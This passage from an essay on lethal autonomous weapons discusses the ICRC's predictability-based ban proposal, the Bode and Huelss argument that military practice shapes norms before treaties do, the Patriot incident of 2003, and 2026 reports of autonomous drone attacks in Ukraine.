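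The ICRC reasons from the user's legal duties. Our commander can't meet the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions without a good idea of what the munitions will do after she releases them. It concludes that she can't lawfully use a weapon she can't predict well enough, and that with a clear ban, armies wouldn't have to learn this through experience.

The ban applies to a weapon's effects, so it needn't cover every weapon whose individual choices are unforeseeable. In a small, well-scouted area, the commander may know enough about the likely harm even though nobody can say which launchers the munitions will hit. She wouldn't know enough in an unfamiliar town where nobody has tested the software. The same weapon could therefore be acceptable in one place and prohibited in the other.

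The word "explain" could make the ban much wider. A strict reading might rule out almost any weapon that uses a neural network to recognise targets, however low its error rate. A looser reading, which requires only knowing when the software tends to fail, would permit many of these weapons. Negotiators would have to choose between the two readings, and their choice might well matter more to armies than the ban itself.

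The law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, which largely covers the worst cases, where nobody can limit a weapon's effects. But each government now decides for itself, usually in secret, whether its weapon is predictable enough. A treaty could give reviewers a common test, and governments would find it harder to defend ignoring that test.

### Practice that runs ahead of the law

The two years of talks may also come too late to set the standard. Bode and Huelss (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* that armed forces shape norms through what they do, long before diplomats agree on any text. They use "norm" to mean a shared sense of what is appropriate, which can change even if the law doesn't. As a precedent, they point to states that acquired armed drones, then came to treat targeted killing as more acceptable and stretched legal ideas such as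 an "imminent" threat to justify it.

Bode and Huelss draw their main evidence on autonomous weapons from air defence. Crews, engineers and trainers have worked with highly automated systems for decades, mostly without debating how much human control was enough. Bode and Huelss think this routine has already set a low standard for human control. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 were in the loop but lacked the information to doubt the computer. If that counts as human control, a treaty that merely requires human control may change very little.

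Directive 3000.09 offers some support for this. The autonomous weapons it exempts from senior review include supervised systems that defend bases and ships, a kind that armed forces were using long before 2012. Even strict critics such as Sharkey allow for them. But an accepted practice can also be a sensible one, and people had little reason to object to guns that shoot down missiles at sea. Nor was everyone comfortable with automation after the Patriot deaths, since the Pentagon's own advisers recommended that operators do more.

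Reports from Ukraine in 2026 fit the theory better. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a claim from June that ten Ukrainian drones lost their communications link, then found and attacked Russian soldiers on their own. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officers found a processor and cameras in it but apparently no antenna, and concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The first report relies on a drone developer's account, and in the second case somebody may have chosen the target before launch. If both reports are accurate, two armies have already gone beyond what many governments in Geneva want to permit.

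Military use of a weapon doesn't always prevent a ban. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for most of a century when more than 120 states signed a ban in 1997, and the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them widely. But blinding lasers had few military uses for which other weapons wouldn't work. Drones that can keep attacking despite jamming are valuable to both sides in Ukraine, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left the mine treaty because they think they need mines again.
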